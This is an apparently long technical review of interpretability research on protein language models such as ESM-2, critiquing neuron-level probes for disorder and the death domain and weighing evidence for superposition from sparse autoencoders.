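The probes use the Gold labels. Villegas Garcia first trained full-layer probes, whose performance rose sharply over the early layers and was best between about layers 15 and 20, and then trained a probe on each component separately. At layer 20, component 1542 had the highest F1 score of all 2,560 components. The thesis gives these scores only as plots, which show single-component scores at layer 20 ranging from roughly 0.35 to 0.5. Component 1542 scored well below the full-layer probe.

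This ranking is unlikely to be a coincidence. The component stood out because of its size, which has no obvious connection to disorder. If size and disorder were unrelated, the component would have had about a 1 in 2,560 chance of also being the best disorder predictor at a given layer. Even so, the component may not represent disorder, because its size and its ability to predict disorder could be linked in some other way.

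### What an F1 score of 0.5 is worth

The thesis doesn't give p, the share of residues that are disordered. A classifier that labels every residue as disordered would have an F1 score of 2p/(1 + p), so without knowing p, we can't tell whether an F1 score of 0.5 is very good or no better than that baseline.

One plausible value for p comes from CAID, a community test of disorder prediction programs. Zhao and Kurgan count 54,820 disordered residues out of 337,908 in its data, or 16%. In human proteins, about 30% of residues are disordered. The share in Villegas Garcia's dataset could be higher than either, because it contains only proteins with disorder annotations and its labels combine several sources.

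The table shows how much the share matters. The last column gives the AUC implied by an F1 of 0.5, assuming that the probe is equally accurate on disordered and ordered residues and that the component's values follow bell curves of the same width in both groups.

| Share of residues disordered | F1 of "always yes" | AUC implied by an F1 of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| 30% | 0.46 | 0.67 |
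| 33% | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The best program in CAID had an F1 of 0.521, according to the results in *S-Pred*. If the share were 16%, component 1542 alone would almost match that, even though ESM-2 was not trained on disorder labels. The two datasets have different labels, so this comparison is loose, but it is a reason to suspect that the share in Villegas Garcia's data is higher.

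The scores of the weakest components also help estimate p, the share of residues that are disordered. When disordered residues are the minority, an ordinary logistic probe on an uninformative component labels every residue as ordered, and its F1 is zero. The plotted scores start at around 0.35, so the training probably gave the two classes equal weight. A probe on an uninformative component would then label about half of all residues as disordered, for an F1 of p/(p + 0.5), which equals 0.35 when p is 0.27. At that share, labeling every residue as disordered gives an F1 of 0.42, and an F1 of 0.5 implies an AUC of about 0.71. If even the weakest components contain a little information about disorder, p is lower and component 1542's AUC is above 0.71.

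These are rough estimates from a plot, but they suggest that the neuron indicates disorder moderately well, about as well as UniRep's unit 341 indicates helices.

The thesis also doesn't describe a split between training and test proteins for these probes. This matters little for a single-component probe, which can hardly memorise anything, but it matters more for the full-layer probe. According to *MobiDB*, the database copies curated regions to relatives that are more than 80% similar, so even a random split could put near-copies on both sides. The gap between component 1542 and the full layer may therefore be somewhat smaller than it looks. It probably wouldn't disappear, since the 3,513 proteins contain far more residues than the probe has weights.

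### Disorder as punctuation

Villegas Garcia suggests that disordered regions could play the role in protein models that punctuation plays in text models. They are common, so a model could use them as anchors, as text models use "." or "and". The high values on the start and end markers fit this idea, because massive activations in text models also tend to occur on starting tokens and punctuation.

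The comparison with text models is weak in one respect. Sun and colleagues think text models store constants on punctuation because these tokens carry little meaning, so little is lost by overwriting them. Punctuation tokens are also few, whereas disordered residues make up a sixth to a third of the total. Many of these residues belong to binding or signalling sites, so storing constants on them could overwrite information the model needs.

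Another version of the idea is that disordered regions separate folded domains as commas separate clauses. If so, component 1542 should behave differently in a linker between two domains than in a fully disordered protein, even though the linker is just as disordered. Researchers could check this using MobiDB's existing labels for flexible linkers.

Researchers could also look at attention. In text models, tokens with massive activations receive most of the attention. If disordered residues are anchors, other residues should attend to them unusually strongly, and setting component 1542 on the disordered residues to its value on ordered ones should weaken that attention. Without such an experiment, the punctuation idea is an interesting guess based on a correlation.

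### Other explanations for the signal

Component 1542 could be a general bias term that happens to vary with disorder. *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) reports that outlier components in text models differ from others mostly in their average, not in how widely they vary. A large average doesn't help a probe, because the probe's offset can cancel it. The disorder signal must therefore come from variation around the average, and that variation could be a side effect of whatever makes the component large.

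ESM-2's normalisation makes it harder to tell what such variation does. Before each attention or feed-forward step, the model subtracts the average of the vector's components and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose component 1542 is 2,000 on one residue and 1,000 on another, and the other components have a standard deviation of 10 on both. After normalisation, but before the learned scaling that follows, component 1542 is about 49 on the first residue and 45 on the second, so most of the difference is gone. The other components, however, are now 84% larger on the second residue. The difference in component 1542 would therefore reach the next layer mainly as a change in the size of the other components.

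The intervention of Sun and colleagues would be a good test of whether ESM-2 uses component 1542 as a constant. If setting the component to its average on every residue left the model's predictions unchanged, then the model would be using it that way, whatever information a probe can extract from it. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced massive activations in text models to a single component in the input of one feed-forward block. A similar search in ESM-2 could reveal what makes component 1542 rise or fall.

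The component may instead track how hard a residue is to predict. In text models, according to *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025), outlier dimensions in the last layer push predictions towards frequent words. A protein model may need a similar default in disordered regions, where the surrounding sequence often gives few clues to a hidden residue. Component 1542's disorder score rises again in the final layer, but this is only weak evidence for the explanation. A direct test would check whether the component still predicts disorder among residues that are equally hard for the model to predict.

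Amino-acid composition is probably the most serious alternative explanation. Programs can predict disorder from the local mix of amino acids, as *Databases for intrinsically disordered proteins* explains. IUPred, which works largely this way, had an F1 of about 0.47 in CAID, not far below the best program's 0.52. A local average would also change slowly along the chain, as component 1542 seems to do in disordered regions. The obvious control is a probe given only the frequencies of the 20 amino acids in a window around each residue. If adding component 1542 did not improve the probe's predictions, there would be no reason to think the component represents more than composition.

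Low complexity is a related problem. Some stretches of protein contain only a few kinds of amino acid, such as long runs of glutamine, and many of these are disordered. But collagen has a very repetitive sequence and forms a regular triple helix, so proteins like it could help separate low complexity from disorder.

The component could also be responding to the ends of the chain. Its values are highest on the start and end markers, and short disordered regions are often near them. The start marker's vector in ESM-2 is so large that *Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models* (2025) repeats part of its analysis without it. *Induction Meets Biology* reports feed-forward neurons in ESM-3 and ESM-C that are selective for the start marker and respond more weakly to the end marker.

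Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Retrieval and competition*, found that the 8M version of ESM-2 also uses the start marker to predict methionine, the amino acid with which proteins normally begin. Attention heads in several layers detect that a hidden residue is in first position, and a head in the last layer then retrieves a signal for methionine from the marker. If component 1542 is part of a similar mechanism in the 3B model, its value could differ near the ends of every protein, disordered or not. Repeating the disorder probe without the first and last 30 residues of each protein would show how much of the score depends on this difference.

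### Whether the best single neuron encodes disorder

Component 1542 ranks first of 2,560, but some component has to, so its rank alone isn't good evidence of encoding. The evidence would be good if the component also came close to the full-layer probe and clearly beat both the always-yes baseline and a composition probe. It falls well short of the full-layer probe, its margin over the always-yes baseline depends on an unreported number, and the thesis doesn't compare it with a composition probe.

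The neuron is certainly not dedicated to disorder, since it takes very large values on ordered residues and on markers that aren't residues. It may be selective for disorder, and my best guess from the available numbers is that it is moderately selective. But most of what ESM-2 3B represents about disorder is probably in other components. The thesis doesn't add those components one at a time to see how quickly the disorder score improves, though it does this for a protein domain called the death domain.

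## The case that a few neurons hold most of a concept

Matching the full-layer probe for disorder might take only a handful of components in addition to component 1542, or it might take hundreds. If a handful is enough, a biologist could study a concept by tracking five or ten numbers instead of 2,560, even though no single neuron encodes it.

### Why a few ambiguous neurons could be enough

A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is a poor detector of any one of them, but several neurons that all respond to one concept can detect it well together if the other concepts they respond to differ.

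Suppose that 1% of residues are in zinc fingers and that three feed-forward neurons are active on all of them. Each neuron is also active on 5% of the other residues, and these sets overlap only by chance. When a given neuron is active, the residue has about a five in six chance of being outside a zinc finger, but when all three are active, that chance falls to about 1 in 80.

A linear probe can pick out these residues by giving the three neurons equal weights and setting the offset so that two active neurons aren't enough. The same neurons can also belong to other groups, so this is a form of superposition, but each concept involves only a few neurons.

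### k-sparse probing in text models

Researchers test this idea with k-sparse probes, in roughly these steps:

1. Record a layer's activations on labelled examples, which are words in text models and residues in protein models.
2. Rank the neurons by how relevant each one seems to the concept.
3. Train a new probe on the top k neurons only. The old weights won't do, because they worked in combination with neurons that are now missing.
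4. Score the new probe on examples that played no part in steps 2 and 3.
5. Repeat with larger values of k, and compare the scores with that of the full-layer probe.

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, applied a version of this procedure to BERT and three other text models. They counted each component of the embeddings from every layer as a neuron, which gives 9,984 neurons for BERT. They added neurons until the retrained probe came within half a percentage point of the full probe's accuracy. 400 neurons were enough to label words by part of speech with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 96.0% using all of them.

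Those 400 neurons are only 4% of the total, but they are still too many to call a few. The smaller probe did memorise less than the full one. Its accuracy was 32 percentage points higher on the real labels than on arbitrary ones, compared with 14 points for the full probe.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for much smaller groups. They probed the feed-forward neurons of seven text models for more than 100 features. They found single neurons in the middle layers that seemed dedicated to broad properties of the text, such as being Python code. Early layers represented many features through small combinations of polysemantic neurons, as in the zinc finger example. For small k, they also used an algorithm that provably finds the best set of k neurons from a shortlist, so a low score is less likely to reflect a poor search.

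The procedure also works for other units, such as the groups of up to 20 sparse autoencoder features that Hinjos and Urcelay use it on. But Gurnee and colleagues chose feed-forward neurons because the axes of the residual stream have no special role. The main study of a protein model applies their method to embedding components, which lie along those axes, so it would be surprising if it found a concept strongly concentrated in a few of them.

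### The death domain in ESM-2 3B

The death domain, PF00531 in Pfam, is a bundle of six helices found in proteins that regulate cell death and inflammation. Villegas Garcia took proteins with this domain from InterPro, ran them through ESM-2 3B, and labelled each residue as inside or outside the domain. For each layer, Villegas Garcia trained a probe on all the components, ranked them by the absolute size of their weights in that probe, and trained new probes on the top k, with k up to 50 (2% of the layer).

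The full-layer probe is almost perfect. The smaller probes' scores rise quickly over the first few components and then flatten. With five components (k = 5), the plotted score ranges from about 0.4 in the worst layers to about 0.9 in the best. The scores peak around layer 24, though the exact layer depends on k.

At layer 24, components 2208, 2430 and 2125 have the largest weights. Villegas Garcia plotted their values along three proteins. The values are higher inside the domain, reaching about 30, and a reader could mark the domain's approximate position by eye. None of these proteins supplied the training data, so the components' large weights are probably not due to chance.

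Villegas Garcia concludes that no single neuron encodes the domain but that a few hold most of the information about it. The thesis's abstract also describes each concept as spread across all the neurons. Both statements can be true if most neurons hold some of the information and a few hold much more than the rest.

The claim that no single neuron is enough needs more support. Villegas Garcia tested every component separately for disorder, but for the death domain, the k = 1 probe used only the component with the largest weight. Some other component could do better alone. The three plotted components also seem to follow the domain in much the same way, so the curve could flatten early partly because they duplicate one another.

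### What two proteins can show

The probes were trained on the residues of one protein, P98150, and tested on those of another, O70510. Villegas Garcia chose two proteins with different combinations of domains, which makes it harder for a probe to succeed by recognising the surrounding protein. But a test on one pair of proteins and one domain out of many thousands, the death domain, can't show how general the result is.

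A domain is a continuous stretch of the chain, and neighbouring residues have similar vectors, so one protein provides far fewer independent examples than it has residues. Suppose a component's values are similar over stretches of about 30 residues. A protein of 300 residues then provides about ten independent observations, perhaps three inside the domain and seven outside. An irrelevant component has about a 1 in 60 chance of separating the two groups perfectly, with its values inside the domain either all higher or all lower than those outside. Among 2,560 irrelevant components, about 43 would separate them by chance.

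These accidental matches wouldn't work on a new protein, so they can't explain the high scores on O70510. But they could easily take up places in the top 50 and push better components down the list.

The test protein, O70510, is also small. It has fewer than 200 residues in the plot, so each one changes the accuracy by at least half a percentage point. With 36 layers to compare, a few residues at the edges of one domain could determine which layer peaks.

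Another problem is that a probe could score well by detecting something more general than a death domain. Gurnee and colleagues give a text example in which a probe trained to tell politicians' names from random words could do well by recognising people's names in general. Here, the negatives are the other parts of a protein, so a neuron that responds to any tight bundle of helices might score as well as one specific to death domains. Proteins with death effector domains or CARD domains, which are related and share the six-helix fold, would be much harder negatives. If the top five components were equally active on those, they would mark the fold rather than the death domain.

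The thesis calls the score F1 in the text but accuracy in the plot's caption. F1 is more likely, because some of the plotted scores are close to 0.2, and a probe with an accuracy of 0.2 would do better with all its answers reversed.

If the score is F1, the start of the curve is hard to interpret. Death domains are usually 80 to 100 residues long, so this one probably makes up about half of O70510, and labelling every residue as part of the domain would give an F1 of about 0.67. A rise from 0.2 to 0.67 could therefore simply mean that the probe flags more residues. A score of 0.9 with five components is well above that baseline and shows that the five are informative.

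### Weights and scale

This ranking, like any based on probe weights, depends on each component's scale and on the penalty for large weights, and the two interact. If two components separate the domain equally well but one has values ten times as large, the larger one gets a tenth of the other's weight when there is no penalty. Under a strong penalty on squared weights, it gets ten times the other's weight, because each unit of weight on it changes the prediction more.

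The thesis mentions neither a penalty nor standardised activations. The choice of penalty matters a lot because the full-layer probe learns 2,561 numbers, while a typical protein has only a few hundred residues. Many sets of weights would fit P98150 perfectly, and the training method determines which one the probe learns.

This is a good reason to doubt that 2208, 2430 and 2125 are the three most informative components, but not that a small group can classify the residues, since a better ranking should, if anything, make the scores rise faster. Gurnee and colleagues improve on a single ranking by cutting the list in stages and retraining the probe after each cut. Villegas Garcia left out a stepwise search because it required too much computation.

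### An evenly spread signal also gives a flattening curve

A larger problem is that the shape of the curve doesn't show whether the information is concentrated, because an evenly spread signal gives a similar shape.

Suppose the average value of every component of a layer is 0.5 standard deviations higher inside a domain than outside, and the noise in each component is independent and normally distributed. Each component then carries the same small amount of information about the domain, so the best probe on k of them adds up their values.

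The sum's average is 0.5k higher inside the domain, while its standard deviation is √k. In standard deviations, the separation is therefore 0.5√k. AUC compares a random residue from inside the domain with one from outside, and the difference between their sums has a standard deviation √2 times as large as that of one sum, so

AUC = Φ(0.5√k / √2) = Φ(0.5√(k/2)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. If half of the residues are inside the domain, the best accuracy is Φ(0.25√k), and with errors balanced between the two groups, F1 has the same value.

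| Components in the probe, k | AUC | Accuracy and F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| 25 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The first ten components raise the AUC from 0.50 to 0.87, and the next 40 add only 0.12. But those ten would hold just 0.4% of the signal if all 2,560 components carried it equally, so the curve alone doesn't show that most of the information is in the first ten.

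The curve flattens for two reasons unrelated to how concentrated the concept is. The separation grows with the square root of k, so doubling it takes four times as many components. AUC also can't exceed 1, so once a probe is nearly perfect, the remaining components can barely raise it, even if they contain a lot of information about the concept.

The death domain curve seems to rise faster than this one, with a score of roughly 0.9 at k = 5 instead of 0.71, so a perfectly even signal of this strength is a poor match. But a signal can be uneven without being concentrated in a few components. Suppose the separations follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. Some components are then higher inside the domain, some are lower, and most barely differ. We would expect this pattern if the concept were a direction with no particular relation to the components.

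With 2,560 components to choose from, the best one would have an AUC of about 0.78, the best five together about 0.94 and the best ten about 0.98. The best five would have an accuracy of about 0.87, close to the score in the thesis, yet they would hold only about 2% of the signal, measured by the squares of the separations.

These figures are only illustrative because real components have correlated noise, but they show that a probe on a few components can be nearly perfect when most of the information is elsewhere. The death domain result therefore shows that a few components are sufficient for the task, but not that they hold most of what ESM-2 represents about the domain.

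### Random sets and removal

Two more tests would make it much easier to tell whether a few neurons hold most of a concept. One is to train probes on random sets of k components and compare them with a probe trained on the top k. The other is to remove the top k and train a new probe on all the remaining components in the layer.

The table gives the expected AUCs for three idealised layers of 2,560 components. In the first, ten components carry the whole signal, each with a separation of one standard deviation. The other two have the even signal and the bell curve described above.

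| Where the signal sits | Top ten | Ten at random | All except the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| In ten components | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| In all components, equally | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| In all components, on a bell curve | 0.98 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

Random sets of components do as well as the top ten when the signal is spread evenly. The top ten do better when the signal follows a bell curve, and a researcher who ran only this test could mistake that advantage for concentration. Removing the top ten and training a new probe distinguishes a bell curve from concentration, because the new probe drops to chance only if the top ten held all of the signal.

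If a network stores a concept in ten components and keeps a second copy in ten others, a new full-layer probe would still recover fully after the first ten are removed, even though each copy is concentrated. Retraining small probes on the remaining components would reveal the second copy, because the next ten would do about as well as the first ten and performance would collapse once they were removed too. The full-layer probe also needs many proteins, or it could do well by memorising.

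Durrani and colleagues ran a comparison with random sets of neurons in their text models. They kept a fifth of the neurons, set the rest to zero, and measured the original probe's accuracy without retraining it. These are the results for BERT on two tasks, labelling parts of speech and labelling each word's grammatical role in its sentence.

| Task | All neurons | Top fifth | Random fifth | Bottom fifth |
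|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 96.0% | 90.2% | 28.5% | 16.9% |
| Grammatical role | 92.2% | 75.1% | 71.1% | 59.1% |

The choice of neurons matters a great deal for parts of speech. For grammatical roles, a random fifth of the neurons works almost as well as the top fifth. Durrani and colleagues take this as a sign that the network stores information about grammatical roles more widely and with more redundancy. Matching the full probe took 1,500 neurons for grammatical roles, compared with 400 for parts of speech.

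Protein concepts could well differ in the same way. A zinc finger has a short, distinctive motif, while disorder depends on the general composition of a long stretch of sequence, so there is no reason to expect both to involve the same number of components. The death domain alone can't show how many components other domains involve, let alone concepts in general.

### Which layers have the most information

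The death domain scores at k = 5 more than double from the worst layers to the best. Villegas Garcia suggests that the representation is also sparsest in the best layers, with fewer components holding the information. But a five-component probe can improve either because those five hold a larger share of the signal or because the whole layer has more of it. Telling these apart requires comparing its score with the full-layer probe's at each layer.

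The scores of full-layer probes vary a lot with depth. In *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models*, Joeres, Senatorov and colleagues (2026) trained probes on every layer of 13 models, including five sizes of ESM-2, for 15 tasks. On tasks with one label per protein, such as its fold or solubility, scores typically rise steeply over the first layers, peak before the last layer and then decline. On tasks with one label per residue (secondary structure and binding to small molecules), scores rise almost all the way to the last layer.

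The last layer gave the best linear probe in 39 of 186 combinations of model and task. That is 21%, compared with about 3% if all 33 layers of ESM-2 650M were equally good. The size of the loss from using the last layer is more informative, and on some tasks it is large. Cutting a model off at its best layer improved performance by up to 37%.

Joeres and colleagues think that the pattern depends on how similar a task is to the model's training. Probes for the hidden amino acid improve with almost every layer. When they trained ESM-2 150M further on six protein-level tasks, probes for those tasks generally improved with depth too, while probes for the hidden amino acid got worse. The improvement is partly unavoidable, because the extra training directly optimizes the last layer for the new task. The result still shows that a peak in the middle layers isn't a fixed property of the architecture.

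Other work supports the same conclusion for tasks that don't involve structure. *Protein Language Models Diverge from Natural Language* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues (2024) found ESM-2's performance on such tasks levels off in the middle layers. Joeres and colleagues report that Kumar (2025) evaluated all 33 layers of an ESM-2 model for predicting kinase function, and that averaging the middle to final layers worked better than using the final layer alone.

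Domain membership is between the two kinds of task, because each residue has its own label but the label depends on a long stretch of the chain. In eight models from the ESM-2 and AMPLIFY families, tested on 22 concepts from annotations of human proteins, the middle layers capture domains best. That fits reasonably well with the death domain's peak around layer 24 of 36. In the same models, secondary structure is easiest to read from somewhat earlier layers than domains, which is hard to reconcile with the steady rise that Joeres and colleagues found.

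A layer also holds more information about some concepts than others. In ESM-2 650M, Joeres and colleagues' best linear probes had a Matthews correlation (0 for guessing, 1 for perfect prediction) of 0.78 for secondary structure but only 0.33 for binding residues. If five neurons matched the full-layer probe for binding residues, they would hold most of what a linear probe can find, but they would still predict poorly where proteins bind small molecules.

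### Intrinsic dimension

Villegas Garcia connects the best layers to their intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways a set of vectors varies. The intrinsic dimension can be much lower than the number of components in each vector. For example, each point on a coiled wire has three coordinates, but its distance along the wire is enough to locate it, so the intrinsic dimension is one.

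Two-NN, an estimator that the thesis describes, uses only the distances from each vector to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and to its second nearest, r₂. If the vectors vary in d dimensions, the share of them for which r₂/r₁ is greater than x is

x⁻ᵈ.

The intrinsic dimension is 2 if a quarter of the vectors have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as their nearest, and 3 if only an eighth do.

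In protein models, the intrinsic dimension reaches a local minimum in the intermediate layers. Villegas Garcia places the best layers for both the death domain and disorder in this region, and cites earlier work that found evolutionary relationships between proteins easiest to identify there. The thesis interprets the minimum as the point where the model encodes evolutionary information most efficiently.

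The match is suggestive but loose. The best layers are around 24 for the death domain and between 15 and 20 for disorder, so the region has to cover more than a quarter of the network to include both. Many other concepts also peak in the middle, so any quantity with a minimum there would seem related to them. A better test would check, across many models and concepts, whether the layer with the minimum predicts the best layer more accurately than a simple rule such as "two thirds of the way through".

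Even a perfect match wouldn't explain why a few components hold a concept. Intrinsic dimension depends only on the distances between vectors, and rotating all the vectors together doesn't change those distances. But the rotation could turn components 2208, 2430 and 2125 into mixtures of all 2,560 components and completely change the k-sparse curve. A layer with a low intrinsic dimension can therefore hold a concept in a few components or spread it across many.

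## The case that concepts are directions across many neurons

A layer can have a clear direction for a concept even when no neuron tracks it. Many researchers think this is usual in protein models, because the models have more concepts to represent than components. According to this view, called the superposition hypothesis, the directions for concepts don't line up with the neurons, and there are more of these directions than dimensions. The evidence from ESM-2 supports the first claim much better than the second.

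### How a layer could hold more concepts than components

There are more biological concepts than a small protein language model has components in each layer. ESM-2 8M has 320 embedding components per layer, but *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) tested it for 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, and Pfam has more than 20,000 entries. Any of these could help the model predict a hidden residue. If each one needed its own component, the model could not represent most of them.

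However, very few of the 20,000 concepts apply to any one residue. For example, a residue in a kinase domain isn't also in a flagellin or a zinc finger.

A space with 320 dimensions has room for only 320 exactly perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are the same. For two random directions in d dimensions, its typical size is 1/√d, or 0.056 for 320 dimensions. Even among 10,240 random directions in this space, the closest two would be about 72 degrees apart.

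These small overlaps add up when many concepts are present. Suppose a residue's vector is a sum of directions of length 1, one for each concept present. We test for a concept by measuring how far the vector extends along that concept's direction. The concept contributes 1 to this measurement if it is present, and k other present concepts add random interference with a typical size of √(k/320). The table shows how many absent concepts would pass a threshold of 0.5 in a layer that stores 10,240 concepts.

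| Other concepts present | Typical interference | False detections per residue |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 230 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 1,900 |

Superposition therefore works well for rare concepts and badly for common ones. A concept that applies to a third of all residues, such as being in a helix, would often interfere with other concepts, so the model would do better if that concept's direction overlapped with few others.

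This argument shows that superposition is possible and would be useful, but not that training produces it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes small artificial networks, built by Elhage and colleagues in 2022, that learned to represent more features than they had dimensions when the features were sparse. A protein model might instead leave out the less useful concepts.

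### Three concepts in two neurons

The smallest interesting example has two neurons and three concepts, whose directions are 120 degrees apart. Zinc fingers have the direction (1, 0), membrane segments (−0.5, 0.87) and disordered regions (−0.5, −0.87). The last three columns of the table show how far each residue's vector extends along each direction.

| Concepts present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Zinc finger | Membrane | Disorder |
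|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zinc finger | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Membrane | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Disorder | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Zinc finger and disorder | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one concept is present, setting the negative readings to zero gives exactly the right answer. When two are present, their readings are still positive but half as strong. When all three are present, they cancel out, and the readings are the same as for a residue with none of them.

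This fits Shi and colleagues' definition of superposition, in which the directions overlap but a single decoder can still recover each concept to within a stated tolerance. Their definition depends on the decoder because a threshold can greatly affect how well the concepts are recovered. For example, if two rare concepts share one dimension and point in opposite directions, a decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers both almost perfectly, while the best purely linear decoder explains only half of the variance in each.

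Neuron 1 activates most strongly on zinc finger residues, so a labelling method would classify it as a zinc finger neuron. Finding a neuron that matches one concept well therefore doesn't rule out superposition.

### Two concepts in two neurons

Now suppose there are only two concepts, zinc fingers with direction (0.71, 0.71) and membrane segments with direction (0.71, −0.71), both at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Neuron 1 has the same value for both concepts and neuron 2 has opposite values, so both neurons are polysemantic.

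But the two directions are perpendicular, so the concepts don't interfere. A residue with both concepts has the vector (1.41, 0), which has a component of 1 along each direction. If we rotated the axes by 45 degrees, each concept would have its own neuron. This layer isn't using superposition, because it stores two concepts in two dimensions.

Polysemantic neurons alone don't prove superposition. Nothing in the architecture ties concepts to individual embedding components, so we would expect most components to be polysemantic even if ESM-2 8M represented only 100 concepts, fewer than it has dimensions. To show superposition, researchers have to find more separately readable concepts than there are dimensions.

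### How sparse autoencoders find directions

Sparse autoencoders look for these directions without using labels. They approximate a residue's vector x as

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ,

where b is a constant offset, each d is a direction in the learned dictionary, and each f is the activation of that SAE feature on the residue. Simon and Zou used n = 10,240 for ESM-2 8M, which is 32 features for every embedding component.

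In the standard design, the activations come from

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c),

where W is a matrix, c is a list of offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each feature therefore has its own threshold, like a feed-forward neuron. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activations, and λ sets the balance between the two. Training usually keeps each direction at length 1, since otherwise it could lower the penalty just by making the activations smaller and the directions longer.

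The two-neuron examples show why this penalty helps. In the first, an SAE whose dictionary contained only the positive and negative directions of each neuron axis would need activations of 0.5 and 0.87, totalling 1.37, to reconstruct a membrane residue. An SAE with a direction for membrane segments needs one activation of 1. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is lower for the second dictionary.

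The same thing happens in the second example, where the totals are 1.41 and 1. An SAE would find the right directions in both layers, although only one layer uses superposition. The SAE's success therefore shows that the neuron axes are a poor choice of directions, but not that there are more concepts than dimensions.

A popular variant called TopK replaces the penalty with a rule that only the k largest activations can be nonzero. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, used a TopK SAE for the 6-billion-parameter version of ESM-C that converts 2,560 components into 16,384 features, exactly 64 of which are active on each residue. Using only the top 64 features of each protein, a linear classifier picked the right one of 161 enzyme subclasses 79% of the time, compared with 57% for one that used three-residue fragments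 of the sequence. A short list of active features evidently contains a lot of information about function. The experiment doesn't include a classifier trained on the original components, so we can't tell from it whether the features predict function better than neurons do.

### Neurons and SAE features in ESM-2 8M

Simon and Zou made that comparison for all six layers of ESM-2 8M, treating each embedding component as a neuron. They counted a neuron or SAE feature as matching a concept if its F1 was above 0.5 on each of two sets of 25,000 proteins. Their version of F1 counts a domain as found if the neuron or feature is active anywhere inside it.

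| | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Units in each layer | 320 | 10,240 |
| Units that match a concept, best layer | 46 (14%) | 2,548 (25%) |
| Concepts matched, out of 433 | 15 | 143 |

The last row is the most important. The row above it is less impressive than it looks, because the SAE has 32 times as many units and each unit is less than twice as likely to match a concept. The best layer also has about 18 matching features for every concept matched, so many of them must be variants of one another. For example, three features match the beta barrels of TonB-dependent receptors, which import nutrients into bacteria. One is almost perfectly specific to them, with an F1 of 0.998. The other two respond to beta barrels in general and score 0.79 and 0.61.

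The few concepts that neurons match include protein kinase domains, ABC transporter domains and disordered regions. Most are large domains found in many proteins. This fits the idea that common concepts are poorly suited to superposition, though large, common domains may simply be easier to score well on.

### What the shuffled weights rule out

An SAE with 10,240 features might match some concepts by luck, or because a pattern in the sequences is obvious enough to appear in any network's activations. To check this, Simon and Zou shuffled the numbers within each of ESM-2's weight matrices and trained new SAEs on the resulting activations. None of the features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, but hundreds matched individual amino acids.

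A shuffled network still receives the amino acids as input, and each amino acid still produces its own pattern of activations. An SAE can find these patterns even though the network has learned nothing. But the matches to more complex concepts must depend on what ESM-2 learned in training.

This control leaves open why SAE features do better than neurons on the trained model. The advantage could come from the SAE's learned directions or from its having 32 times as many features as there are neurons. An SAE with only 320 features would separate these explanations. If it matched nearly as many concepts as the large SAE, the concepts would mostly be at an angle to the neurons, as in the example with two concepts. If it matched far fewer, the case for superposition would be much stronger.

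The number of matched concepts isn't conclusive either, because 143 concepts would fit into 320 dimensions without overlap. Fewer than 20% of the SAE features match any Swiss-Prot label, and the labels surely miss some of what the model represents. Simon and Zou therefore used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe 1,200 features and predict each feature's activation on other proteins from its description. The median correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.72.

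These descriptions are better tested than Banerjee and colleagues' neuron labels, since Simon and Zou report the correlations and showed proteins from the whole range of activations to Claude. But Claude also received the proteins' annotations when making its predictions, and there is no equivalent test on neurons. If most of the 10,240 features stand for different things, the layer must be using superposition. But the 18 features per concept suggest that many features stand for the same things.

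### Evidence from larger models

A later abstract for *InterPLM* reports that ESM-2 650M captures substantially more concepts than the 8M model, though it gives no numbers. InterPLM's *Sparse Autoencoders for ESM-2 (650M)* lists 10,240 features for the larger model's SAEs too, so the improvement probably isn't due to a larger dictionary. The number of matching features seems to depend on the version of the work. *From conservation scores to language models* (Bulloni, Vescio and colleagues, 2026) gives 2,309 rather than 2,548, but the same 46 neurons and 143 concepts.

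Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, found that sparse features were more interpretable than ESM-2's neurons in every SAE they trained. The same was true of their transcoders, similar networks that learn to reproduce what a part of the model computes instead of reconstructing its activations. Gujral explains in MIT's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* that the original networks "pack information so tightly together that it's hard to interpret the neurons."

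Human ratings also support this view. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on ESM-2 650M in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*. According to Deep Paper's summary, experts in a blinded comparison rated about 80% of the SAE features as interpretable, but only a very small share of the neurons. This result doesn't depend on database labels or an F1 cut-off, although raters may prefer sparse activations simply because a unit that is inactive on most residues is easier to describe.

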